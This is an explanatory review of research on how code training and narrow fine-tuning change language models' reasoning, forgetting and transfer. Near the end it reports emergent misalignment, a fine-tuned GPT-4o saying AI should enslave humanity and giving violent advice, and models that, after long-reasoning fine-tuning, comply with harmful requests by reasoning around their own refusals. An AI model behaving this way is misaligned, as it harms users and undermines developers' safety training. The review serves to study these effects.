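There were several reasons to suspect that training on code had improved chain-of-thought reasoning. OpenAI had not deliberately trained the original GPT-3 on code. A later version, trained to follow instructions, was still much worse at chain-of-thought reasoning than the GPT-3.5 models, so instruction training did not seem to be the cause. PaLM, a Google model with some code in its training data, could reason in steps, and so could the Codex models. The link also seemed intuitive, because writing a procedure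 in a program resembles solving a problem one step at a time.

Fu and colleagues warned that these were only correlations, with no hard evidence of a cause. The first GPT-3.5 model, code-davinci-002, differed from GPT-3 in more than its training on code. Its training data was more recent, and it could take much longer inputs. Fu and colleagues thought it was probably not built on the original GPT-3 and might be considerably larger. Any of these differences could have improved its reasoning.

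Later papers were less cautious. The 2024 survey *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* cites the post as evidence that code has improved chain-of-thought reasoning. A 2023 paper, whose experiment is described below, cites it as having "verified" that models trained on code reason well.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) explain in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that comparing other released models runs into the same difficulty. Many developers don't publish their training data or settings. Meta released a matched pair, Llama 2 and Code Llama, but it made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so Code Llama was trained on more data overall. A pair also can't show how the effect changes with the amount of code. Such comparisons have also reached conflicting results. One found that models trained on code were better at tracking entities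 in a text, while another found no benefit on tests adapted from cognitive psychology.

### Adding code or replacing text

A controlled experiment trains models that differ only in how much code they see. But there are two ways to increase the share of code, and they answer different questions. Petty and colleagues used both. With a code share of 50%, their models saw these amounts of data, in billions of tokens:

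| Training data | Text | Code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 132 | 0 | 132 |
| Code replaces text | 66 | 66 | 132 |
| Code added to text | 132 | 132 | 264 |
| Text only, matched to the larger total | 264 | 0 | 264 |

Replacing text with code keeps the amount of training the same, so it shows whether a token of code helps more than a token of text. But if the model gets worse at something, the missing text could be the cause. Adding code without removing text avoids this problem and is closer to what a developer with spare code would do. However, the model then trains for longer, which could improve it regardless of the extra data's content. The comparison in the last row of the table controls for this.

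An earlier experiment added code without this control. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 100 gigabytes of mostly Chinese text and 50 gigabytes of Python. They compared it with two existing models trained on text:

| Test | Text, 2.6 billion parameters | Text, 13 billion parameters | Text and code, 2.6 billion parameters |
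|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4% | 45.5% | 40.9% |
| Chinese law exam | 27.0% | 27.0% | 28.7% |
| Science questions | 45.9% | 45.2% | 46.1% |
| Analogies | 32.2% | 35.5% | 36.1% |

The model trained on code did better than the text model of the same size on all four tests, but most of the gains are tiny. The logic scores correspond to 8, 10 and 9 correct answers out of 22, so the gain in logic is probably one more correct answer. On a reading-comprehension test, adding code reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 15.3% to 8.7%.

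The experiment also can't separate the effect of code from the effect of more training. Petty and colleagues calculate that the model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens, compared with 26.5 billion for the text model of the same size. The two models also differed slightly in design and training settings.

Ma and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought reasoning, with the reasoning steps supplied in the prompt. These steps raised the analogy score by 37.3 points for the text model and 36.7 points for the model trained with code, so training on code made almost no difference to how much the model gained from them. The test didn't measure whether the models could write their own reasoning steps.

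### What happens when code replaces text

The largest of these pretraining studies is Cohere's *To Code, or Not to Code?*, in which Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. For one experiment, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up between 0% and 100% of the data.

The model trained on 25% code had the highest average score on 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language, 3.4% above the model trained on no code. Scores stayed at about that level up to 75% code, but the model trained only on code scored 18.3% below the one trained on none. These differences in score are relative, so a 3.4% gain on a score of 40 would be 1.4 points.

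Knowledge of facts declined as code replaced text, which is unsurprising because source code contains few answers to trivia questions. It was 3.4% lower with 25% code, 31% lower with 75% and 86% lower with code alone. Code still seems useful for reasoning at 25%, since the model reasoned slightly better with a quarter less text.

The order of the data also mattered. One model trained first on 200 billion tokens of code, then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. It scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text, although it had seen less than half as much text. A model trained on an equal mix of code and text throughout scored only 3.2% higher than the text-only model.

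This is some of the best evidence that code helps with more than coding, but it has two weaknesses. A fifth of the "code" in the first stage was markup such as Markdown and HTML, which often contains ordinary English. Also, no model trained on text in two separate stages, so part of the gain could come from the two-stage schedule. Schedules had a large effect in Kotha and Liang's fine-tuning experiments.

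Aryabumi and colleagues also had a language model compare answers to 200 open-ended prompts. Models trained with code beat the text-only model 6.6 percentage points more often than they lost to it. With so few prompts, that gap is about one standard error and could easily be chance.

Code also helped at the end of pretraining, when the team trained a model on 40 billion tokens of high-quality data. When 20% of this data was code, reasoning improved by 3.6% and factual knowledge by 10.1%. Without code, reasoning did not improve and knowledge rose by only 3.1%. The gain in knowledge is surprising because more code had reduced knowledge in the earlier experiment. Perhaps a small amount of code late in training has a different effect from a large amount at the start.

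The main patterns were the same at 2.8 billion parameters, though the trade-off between language tasks and coding became steeper. The researchers told readers to expect similar results in larger models, but VentureBeat reports that they couldn't afford to test this.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

Petty and colleagues looked more closely at individual tasks. They trained each of their 374-million-parameter models five times, with different random seeds. The share of code ranged from 0% to 90% when it replaced text, and from 0% to 50% when it was added to the text.

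The clearest gains came on tasks with a formal output. In one, the model translates sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a notation that records who did what to what. The hardest questions use familiar grammar in new positions. On these, a linear fit to the results rises by 14.7 percentage points between no code and all code when code replaces text, and by 16.5 points when code is added. Since added code never exceeded half of the data, the fitted gain within the tested range was about 8 points. The models with added code also beat text-only models trained on the same total amount of data, so longer training can't explain the gain.

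With more code in training, the models improved at putting the right words in the right roles, not at closing brackets. Petty and colleagues found that more code had almost no effect on how often the brackets balanced.

Multiple-choice arithmetic improved too, and the benefit was larger for numbers with more digits. When code replaced text, scores peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall.

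Other tasks got worse as the share of code increased:

- turning active sentences into passive ones
- finding the meaning shared by related words, such as "pyre" and "pyrotechnics"
- working out what a speaker means by an indirect answer
- answering general-knowledge questions, such as how many legs a horse has
- reasoning about imaginary situations.

These losses appeared even when the models were trained on just as much text as before, so missing text can't be the whole explanation. Petty and colleagues suggest that a smaller share of ordinary language in the training data weakens the abilities a model needs for such tasks.

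To test whether code helps overall, the paper fits a line for each non-code task in BIG-Bench, relating the score to the share of code in the training data. It then shuffles the code shares at random, refits the lines and compares the two sets of slopes. For multiple-choice tasks with code replacing text, code significantly increased the spread of the slopes (p = 0.0002) and raised the top quarter of them (p = 0.006), but the average slope did not change significantly. The paper nevertheless concludes that code tends to improve performance in aggregate, which is stronger than this test supports. A safer reading is that code changes which tasks a model is good at, with large benefits for some.

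### Fine-tuning on conversations about code

A small amount of code can also affect reasoning when used in fine-tuning. In *Unveiling the Impact of Coding Data Instruction Fine-Tuning on Large Language Models Reasoning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to sort a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT into code, mathematics and everything else. They discarded the mathematics and kept 10,196 conversations about code. They made three training sets of that size, with no code, half code and all code, and fine-tuned models from six families on each.

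The table shows average accuracy on 12 reasoning tests:

| Model | No code | Half code | All code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B | 23.2% | 25.0% | 27.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.7% | 29.2% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 42.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.0% | 43.9% | 52.3% |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 42.2% | 44.9% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 22.3% | 23.7% | 30.0% |

Every model family improved, by 1.5 points (Llama-3, with half code) to 10.3 points (Mistral, with all code). Zhang and colleagues think differences in pretraining could explain the range. With so few conversations, the fine-tuning probably brought out existing abilities more than it taught new ones.

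The averages hide large differences between kinds of reasoning. These are the averages for Llama-2 13B, with four tests of each kind:

| Kind of reasoning | No code | Half code | All code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 38.0% | 47.4% | 53.3% |
| Logical | 14.7% | 19.3% | 21.8% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 45.7% | 44.8% | 40.7% |

The symbolic tests are simple exercises such as joining the first letters of several names, reversing a list or working out whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it. These resemble routine programming tasks, so a gain on them shows less transfer beyond coding than the word "reasoning" suggests. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the same model's score fell from 28.1% to 22.1%. The study could have found that code did harm if it had used more mathematics tests and fewer symbolic ones.

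Of the questions that Llama-2 13B got right only after training on code, it answered about 91% in plain text rather than by writing a program. For Llama-1 13B, the figure was 81%.

Ma and colleagues had less consistent results from fine-tuning. When they added code to the instruction data for their 2.6-billion-parameter text model, its scores rose in logic and law but fell by 1.0 point in science and 1.8 points in analogies. They concluded that code improves general reasoning more during pretraining than during fine-tuning.

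### What in code does the work?

Code has strict syntax, reuses the same names and functions in new combinations, and often comes with explanations in English, all of which could help with reasoning. Petty and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on artificial formal languages also helped models combine familiar parts in new ways, so some of the benefit may not be specific to code.

The quality of the code and the material around it both seem to matter. Aryabumi and colleagues trained models entirely on code, then tried replacing part of it. Replacing 15% of the code with discussions, notebooks and similar material improved reasoning by 6.3% but made coding worse. Replacing 10% with Python problems that had formally verified solutions improved reasoning by 9% and coding by 44.9%.

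Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to separate the features by damaging them one at a time. They collected 120,000 programming instructions, had GPT-4o-mini write answers in ten programming languages, and made altered versions of the answers. They then fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in 3,331 experiments.

Some of the changes affected the code's structure, for example by removing all spaces and line breaks or rewriting the program in an invented language. Others affected its meaning to a reader by replacing variable names with labels such as "var_1", swapping keywords for nonsense words, or moving comments to the wrong places.

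Changing the code's structure usually hurt performance more than changing its meaning, especially in mathematics and coding, and the difference was clearer in larger models. Even absurd comments that contradicted the code often did little harm. The models seem to have learned a good deal from recurring patterns in layout and syntax, whether or not the words made sense.

Code can help even when it can't be run. On tasks other than code generation, training on pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) or flowcharts often worked as well as training on the original programs, or better. Rewriting the programs as numbered steps in ordinary English generally gave the worst results. This casts doubt on the idea that code helps simply because it shows a procedure step by step, since the English versions described the same procedures. Compact, regular notation may matter more.

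The comparison between structure and meaning is not clear-cut, because the average for the structural group combines pseudocode, which worked well, with English steps, which didn't. Several of the changes also altered the length of the training data.

The choice of programming language made a smaller difference. Models trained on Python often did best on language tasks, while those trained on Java or Rust were often among the best at mathematics. Waheed and colleagues suggest that the extra detail in lower-level languages might help with mathematics, but they didn't test this.

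Their evidence that code is better than text is also weaker than it first appears. On each task, they compared four models: one without fine-tuning and three fine-tuned on text, code or a mixture of the two. Either the code model or the mixed model came first on 64% of language tasks and 86% of mathematics and code-understanding tasks. If all four models were equally good, one of those two would still come first about half the time, so the advantage on language tasks is modest. The text and code datasets also contained different questions.

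### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the company gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to have these abilities and described them as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

The model's test scores fit that account. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model, lists 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, the score rose from 66.6% to 83.1%, according to the newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. But Anthropic could have gotten the same scores by improving the model's training in both coding and security.

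Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, suspects specialised training was the main cause. He thinks Mythos was probably the first model to go through serious reinforcement learning aimed at these abilities. This is plausible, because a computer can often check automatically whether an attack worked. However, Millidge has no direct evidence of how Anthropic trained the model.

The newsletter reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos on security-related tasks. This is a stronger claim than saying that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to hack, because a model can read about security flaws in its pretraining data, or practise fixing them as part of ordinary programming, without any training meant to produce hacking skills.

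It is also unclear how unusual the jump was. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks as "a step-change". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a step up, but in a field where models were already improving quickly. A review by Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

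Epoch AI also mentions sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. That makes a breakthrough unique to Anthropic less likely, but it doesn't favour either explanation of the hacking ability, since OpenAI could have improved its model's general skills, trained it on security tasks or done both.

A newer version of Mythos Preview did better still about a month after the announcement. It completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Either more general training or more practice on security could have produced this improvement.

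If Anthropic is right, any developer that makes its models much better at coding and long tasks should expect them to become better at hacking too, even if it isn't trying to improve that skill. Under Millidge's explanation, developers have more choice about whether their models learn to hack, but others could copy the ability by building suitable training tasks.

To tell whether the security tasks caused the improvement in hacking, Anthropic would need to train two otherwise identical versions of the model, one with those tasks and one without. A third version with less training on code would show how much coding contributed. Without such a comparison, we know only that coding and hacking improved together. Even if Anthropic's account is correct, code was only one cause, alongside reasoning and autonomy, and attacking software consists largely of reading and writing programs. Mythos is therefore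 weak evidence that training on code improves abilities far from coding.

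## What does narrow fine-tuning do to the rest of the model?

Fine-tuning a model on one subject also changes how it handles others. The model can lose skills, which researchers call forgetting, or improve in subjects the training data never covered. In one well-known case, training a model to write insecure code led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

### Why training on one task disturbs others

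A language model uses the same parameters to write Python, answer questions about law and follow instructions. Fine-tuning adjusts these parameters using only the loss on the new data, and that loss doesn't measure damage to other skills.

For one small update, the damage is easy to estimate. Let g_new be the gradient of the new task's loss, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and let g_old be the same for an old task. Training moves the parameters by −η · g_new, where η is the learning rate, so the old task's loss changes by about

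−η (g_old · g_new).

Fine-tuning on the new task also lowers the old task's loss (transfer) if the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions, but raises it (forgetting) if they point in opposing directions.

Nobody can test a model on everything it used to do. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, therefore looked for a warning sign that shows up on the new task itself. They trained many versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, some with supervised fine-tuning and some with reinforcement learning, and then ran six unrelated tests. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's answers. The measure is the KL divergence,

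KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) · log(π₀(y) / π(y)),

where π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before fine-tuning and π(y) the probability afterwards. A curve based on this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image network that the team could study more thoroughly, it explained 96%. The size of the change in the parameters was not a consistent predictor.

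The image network had to name any even digit when it saw an even one, and any odd digit when it saw an odd one, so there were many ways to be right. Suppose it sees an even digit and starts with the probabilities in the top row:

| Network | "4" | "8" | "1" (wrong) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Trained on its own correct answers | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.43 |
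| Trained on examples that all say "8" | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

Both trained networks are right 99% of the time, but one has moved about six times as far from its starting point as the other. Reinforcement learning tends to produce the smaller change because the model generates the answers itself and training makes the correct ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever answers the dataset contains.

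In the language experiments, reinforcement learning left the old skills almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most of all when the new task was mathematics. The source of the answers seems to matter more than the training method. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, the student model forgot no more than its teacher. In the image task, they worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

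Using a small adapter also limits the disturbance. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a layer's original matrix W, so the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. With a typical rank of 16, B and A together have only 131,072. The adapter can then respond to just 16 directions among the layer's 4,096 input dimensions, and the layer handles the rest of the input as before. A shift in a few directions can still affect many answers, but the developer can remove the adapter to get the original model back.

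### How large are the losses?

With an adapter and carefully checked data, the losses can be small. Form is a programming language that particle physicists use to process very long formulas, and Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, could not write a working program in it. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, trained an adapter with about 0.5% as many parameters as the model on 4,633 examples. This took 35 minutes on one processor. The new model solved 97.7% of 664 fully specified problems in Form, and its scores elsewhere fell slightly:

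| Test | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 9,183 | 76.5% | 73.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 200 | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| Python (HumanEval) | 164 | 63.4% | 62.8% |

The drops in mathematics and Python are three problems and one problem, which could easily be chance. The drop on MMLU is about 240 questions, too many to dismiss. Chargeishvili credits the adapter with preventing worse forgetting. That is plausible, but showing it would require comparing the model with one whose parameters were all trained on the same examples.

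The choice of examples made a much larger difference to the new skill. Chargeishvili trained another version on 2,465 programs that had passed the same checks but all had precise instructions and known outputs. This version solved 96.1% of the fully specified problems, but on 100 open-ended tasks only 29 of its programs ran, compared with 83 for the model trained on the full mixture of programs, tutorials and questions about the language.

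The uniform data taught a narrow skill without destroying a broader one. Chargeishvili describes the result as a collapse that destroyed an ability, but the original model had scored zero on the open-ended tasks, so it had no such ability to lose. When the prompt included a guide to Form's syntax, programs ran on 34 of the tasks for the original model, 62 for the one trained on uniform data and 88 for the one trained on the mixture. On an earlier version of the test, 2,316 mixed examples gave a score of 83.2% and 2,465 uniform ones gave 26.7%, so the number of examples doesn't explain the uniform data's weaker results.

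A program that runs may still do the wrong thing. The model trained on the full mixture produced the expected output on only 18% of the 89 open-ended tasks with a checkable result. Vague instructions caused some of these failures.

Fine-tuning can even make a model worse at the subject it is training on. For *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026), the team trained two models on 34,999 Python questions with answers, going through them once. They tested the models on extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, and on two sets of recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench:

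| Test | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a code model | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general model |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 78.7% → 70.1% | 82.9% → 68.3% |
| MBPP+ | 63.5% → 66.7% | 65.6% → 63.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, version 5 | 21.3% → 17.1% | 30.5% → 22.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, version 6 | 20.5% → 16.0% | 28.3% → 21.5% |
| Average | 46.0% → 42.5% | 51.8% → 43.9% |

Alibaba had already trained both models to program. A likely explanation is that they learned little from the new examples but still shifted towards another writer's way of answering.

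The PriFT method tries to reduce that pull by giving each token its own weight in the loss:

−Σ m_t · log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

In the simplest version, m_t is the probability the original model gave the token. A token with a probability of 80% counts eight times as much as one with 10%, so the model learns mostly from tokens it already gave a high probability. This weighting raised the general model's average to 55.3%, above its starting score, but the code model's average was only 43.0%. Another version, which drops poorly supported tokens and weights the rest equally, brought the code model to 46.3%, barely above its starting score.

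The weights can also limit learning in an unfamiliar subject, where the most important tokens may be ones to which the original model assigned low probability. On medical questions, the simple version averaged 38.1%, compared with 42.0% for the version that drops tokens.

### Does reinforcement learning on mathematics help elsewhere?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models with strong mathematics scores and found that many had not improved in other subjects. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually did better outside mathematics than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. Since the models differed in many other ways, the team also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model by both methods, using the same mathematics problems. The supervised model learned from solutions written by a larger Qwen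 model, while the reinforcement learning model was rewarded only for correct final answers.

| Tests | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, four tests | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science, code, planning and medicine, four tests | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, four tests | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval, one of the last four) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

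(The paper prints 60.0% for the second average after reinforcement learning, but the four scores in it average 51.0%.)

Both methods improved other kinds of reasoning, but only supervised fine-tuning worsened performance on the simpler tasks. It also changed the model's token probabilities much more than the other method did, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation of forgetting.

However, some of these scores are too low to measure ability. HaluEval, one of the four simpler tests, asks for yes-or-no judgements about whether a text contains invented facts. Guessing would get about half of the questions right, but the score fell from 35.7% to 2.3% after supervised fine-tuning, so the model must mostly have failed to answer in a form the test could score. Some of the gains may also reflect changes in answer format rather than ability, such as the rise on a planning test from 10.7% for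 the base model to above 65% for both trained models.

Later researchers asked whether supervised fine-tuning had been given a fair chance. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same base model on about 20,000 long mathematics solutions. After one pass, they saw much the same pattern as Huan and colleagues, with a large gain in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. They then continued to eight passes. Many scores outside mathematics fell at first, recovered, and ended above the base model's:

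| Test | Base model | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 55.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 44.1% | 63.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 68.9% |
| Detecting invented facts (HaluEval) | 54.7% | 72.8% |

Early in training, the model wrote very long answers and kept following unproductive lines of reasoning. Later, its answers became shorter, and the correct ones included more checking. A developer who stops after one pass may therefore measure the model at its worst. Repeating the data helped even when the number of updates stayed the same. Eight passes over about 2,500 solutions gave 59.9% on GPQA, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Kopiczko and colleagues found a similar benefit from repetition in mathematics.

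The solutions also had to be good. With lower-quality mathematics solutions, the LiveCodeBench score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. Long solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, raised the LiveCodeBench score to 43.8% and the GPQA score to 53.0%. Countdown teaches no science or programming, so the model probably learned general habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Smaller models gained little or nothing from the same kind of data and tended to copy only the length of the solutions.

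Even after the other scores had recovered, the models complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes after writing in their reasoning that the request was "for educational purposes". The increase was much smaller when Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning from the training solutions and kept the final explanations. The long reasoning seems to have taught the models to work around obstacles, including their own tendency to refuse.

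Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to another imbalance in earlier comparisons. In their setup, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning used one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and averaged its scores on 12 tests in other subjects. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 33.8% to 43.8%, and supervised fine-tuning on one solution per problem did worse.

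Hou and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning performed about as well as reinforcement learning when it used as many answers, about 138,000. Around 98,000 of those answers were wrong, but including them helped, perhaps because many of their intermediate steps were right. In the best dataset, 90% of the answers came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger Qwen model. Fine-tuning on this mix beat reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore carry over just as well, though in this case it needed a model trained with reinforcement learning to supply most of the data.

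None of this shows that the models learned other subjects from mathematics itself. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 5,000 prompts from different sources. For conversation, they used a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

| Training | MATH500 | GPQA | HumanEval | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
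|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 43.4% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics | 65.8% | 10.1% | 62.2% | 5.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 79.8% | 43.4% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on conversation | 79.2% | 49.0% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the HumanEval score by 24 points, although the training set contained almost no programming. But training on ordinary conversation raised it just as much, and improved the mathematics score nearly as much as training on mathematics did. The simplest explanation is that either kind of training helped this base model use abilities it already had. The model had made most of its gains in mathematics and code after only 1,000 prompts. Good conversation was harder to achieve and required both conversational prompts and the reward model.

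The GPQA score of 10.1% after supervised fine-tuning also can't be taken at face value, because the questions have four options and guessing would score about 25%.

Training a model on mathematics or code seems to help it with the other more than with subjects such as law and medicine. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they started from. Those trained on mathematics, code or both improved at both, but on average did not improve on legal, medical, financial and fact-checking questions. Mathematics and code both reward a fixed sequence of precise steps. The other questions depend more on knowledge and on judging incomplete information, and a model can't learn either by attempting mathematics problems.

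Across the 18 models, scores rose by an average of 2.9 points in the subjects they were trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. The average fall is misleading because three models lost between 23 and 28 points, while the other 15 gained an average of 1.3 points outside their training subjects.

Hu and colleagues also trained one small DeepSeek model separately on 40,000 problems in mathematics, in code and in other subjects. The version trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics but lost 1.8 points elsewhere, even though it improved at code. Training on code helped less with mathematics. A Llama model given the same mathematics training gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere, so training on one subject does not always make a model worse at others.

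*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports the same imbalance for models that learn to pick the best of several answers. Training on mathematics helped them choose between programs, but training on code did little to help them choose between mathematical answers. One suggested reason is that tests for programs are less reliable than checks of mathematical answers, since a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests.

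The effect of fine-tuning also depends on what the model saw in pretraining. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes training on 92,000 problems from six domains. It concludes that reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing knowledge in mathematics, code and science, which pretraining covers well, and is more likely to build new reasoning ability in domains that pretraining covers poorly.

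### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can also change a model's general behaviour in unintended ways. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of their *Nature* article, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time.

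The researchers then asked both models selected questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, meaning answers that conflict with what its developers and users want, about 20% of the time. The original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, the fine-tuned model replied that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. In other cases it gave harmful or violent advice. The 20% figure applies only to the selected questions, not to everyday use.

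Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means that it appeared after fine-tuning on data that contained no examples of it. According to Nature Asia's English summary, the effect also occurred in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, so it isn't limited to one company's models.

The researchers suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task strengthens bad behaviour in general, though they don't know how it spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside the models. They recorded activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt, before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on training prompts overlapped moderately or strongly with those on unrelated test prompts, as one would expect if fine-tuning had altered something the model uses for both.

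The fine-tuned model gives far more misaligned answers to some questions than to others. Zhang and colleagues found that the original model's activations on a question could help predict how misaligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be, so the pattern depends partly on how the model represented the questions before fine-tuning. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example, which suggests that poorly chosen training settings aren't the only cause.

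Emergent misalignment shows that narrow data can have broad effects, but not that it can produce broad skill. Pretraining text contains plenty of threats, villains and bad advice, so GPT-4o could already write misaligned answers before it was fine-tuned. There are also many ways to answer an open question badly, so a general change in tendency is enough to produce a bad answer. A difficult program works only if many details are right, and a change in tendency can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. The loss of safety after training on mathematics is similar to emergent misalignment, because answering a harmful request may require only that the model stop refusing.

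A developer who tests a fine-tuned model only on its new task would miss both problems.

### Mixing in other data

The most direct way to prevent forgetting is to keep training on examples of the old tasks. If they enter each update with weight λ, the old task's loss changes by about

−η (g_old · g_new + λ‖g_old‖²).

The added term always pushes the old loss down. With enough old data, it outweighs any conflict between the tasks, though the model then learns the new task more slowly.

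Poolside does this for its Laguna coding models. Supervised fine-tuning makes up to three passes over about 40 billion tokens, most of them records of agents writing software. About 22% of the tokens come from other kinds of task and are there to limit forgetting. (Another part of the same technical report puts the share at about 15%.)

Before the final stages concentrate on code, a much broader middle stage of about 60 billion tokens gives the model a range of skills. Logic and reasoning make up 40% of that stage, code and agent work 30%, and general conversation 30%. Even with this balance of subjects, early versions of the model sometimes skipped their reasoning, or wrote nonsense in its place, when a prompt offered no tools. They had apparently learned to connect reasoning with the presence of tools. Poolside solved this by balancing features such as tool use and example length across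 all the subjects.

Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but it can still weaken behaviour that its reward doesn't reinforce. Poolside's models tended to forget rules set at the start of a conversation, such as which tools they could use, unless they were specifically trained to follow instructions. They then broke a rule on more than half of the agent tasks and received no reward, without their code being checked. Poolside therefore added generated rules to many of the coding tasks used for supervised fine-tuning, so that the examples showed a model solving the problem while obeying the rules.

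Mixing in other data doesn't have to reduce performance in the narrow domain much. When Yin and colleagues replaced half of their mathematics prompts with conversation and scored everything with the same reward model, the MATH500 score fell only from 78.8% to 78.6%. The conversation score rose from 34.3% to 54.0%, though it remained below the 61.2% from training on conversation alone.

The trade-off is easier to see in pretraining, where many more subjects compete for space. The mixture selected by Poolside's search method greatly improved code and mathematics scores but lowered scores on four tests of common sense and school science by 0.9% to 6.8% in relative terms. The search had prioritized code and mathematics, so the trade-off was partly deliberate.

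### Combining specialists

Developers can also train a separate copy of a model for each subject and combine the copies afterwards. Each copy can then have its own data, rewards and training schedule, and a team can improve one without retraining the others.

Merging combines the parameters directly. If θ₀ is the shared starting model and θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the specialists, a simple merged model is

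θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …,

where each λ sets how much of a specialist's change to keep. Giagnorio and colleagues used this kind of arithmetic to add instruction-following to a model that had just learned Gleam. It needs no further training, but each specialist learned its change without the others. Where two changes push a parameter in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and both skills can suffer.

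Merging models is safest when they are nearly alike. At the end of Laguna XS.2's pretraining, Poolside averages the last ten checkpoints, giving later ones more weight. Because these come from one training run, averaging smooths out random variation between them and doesn't need to combine different skills.

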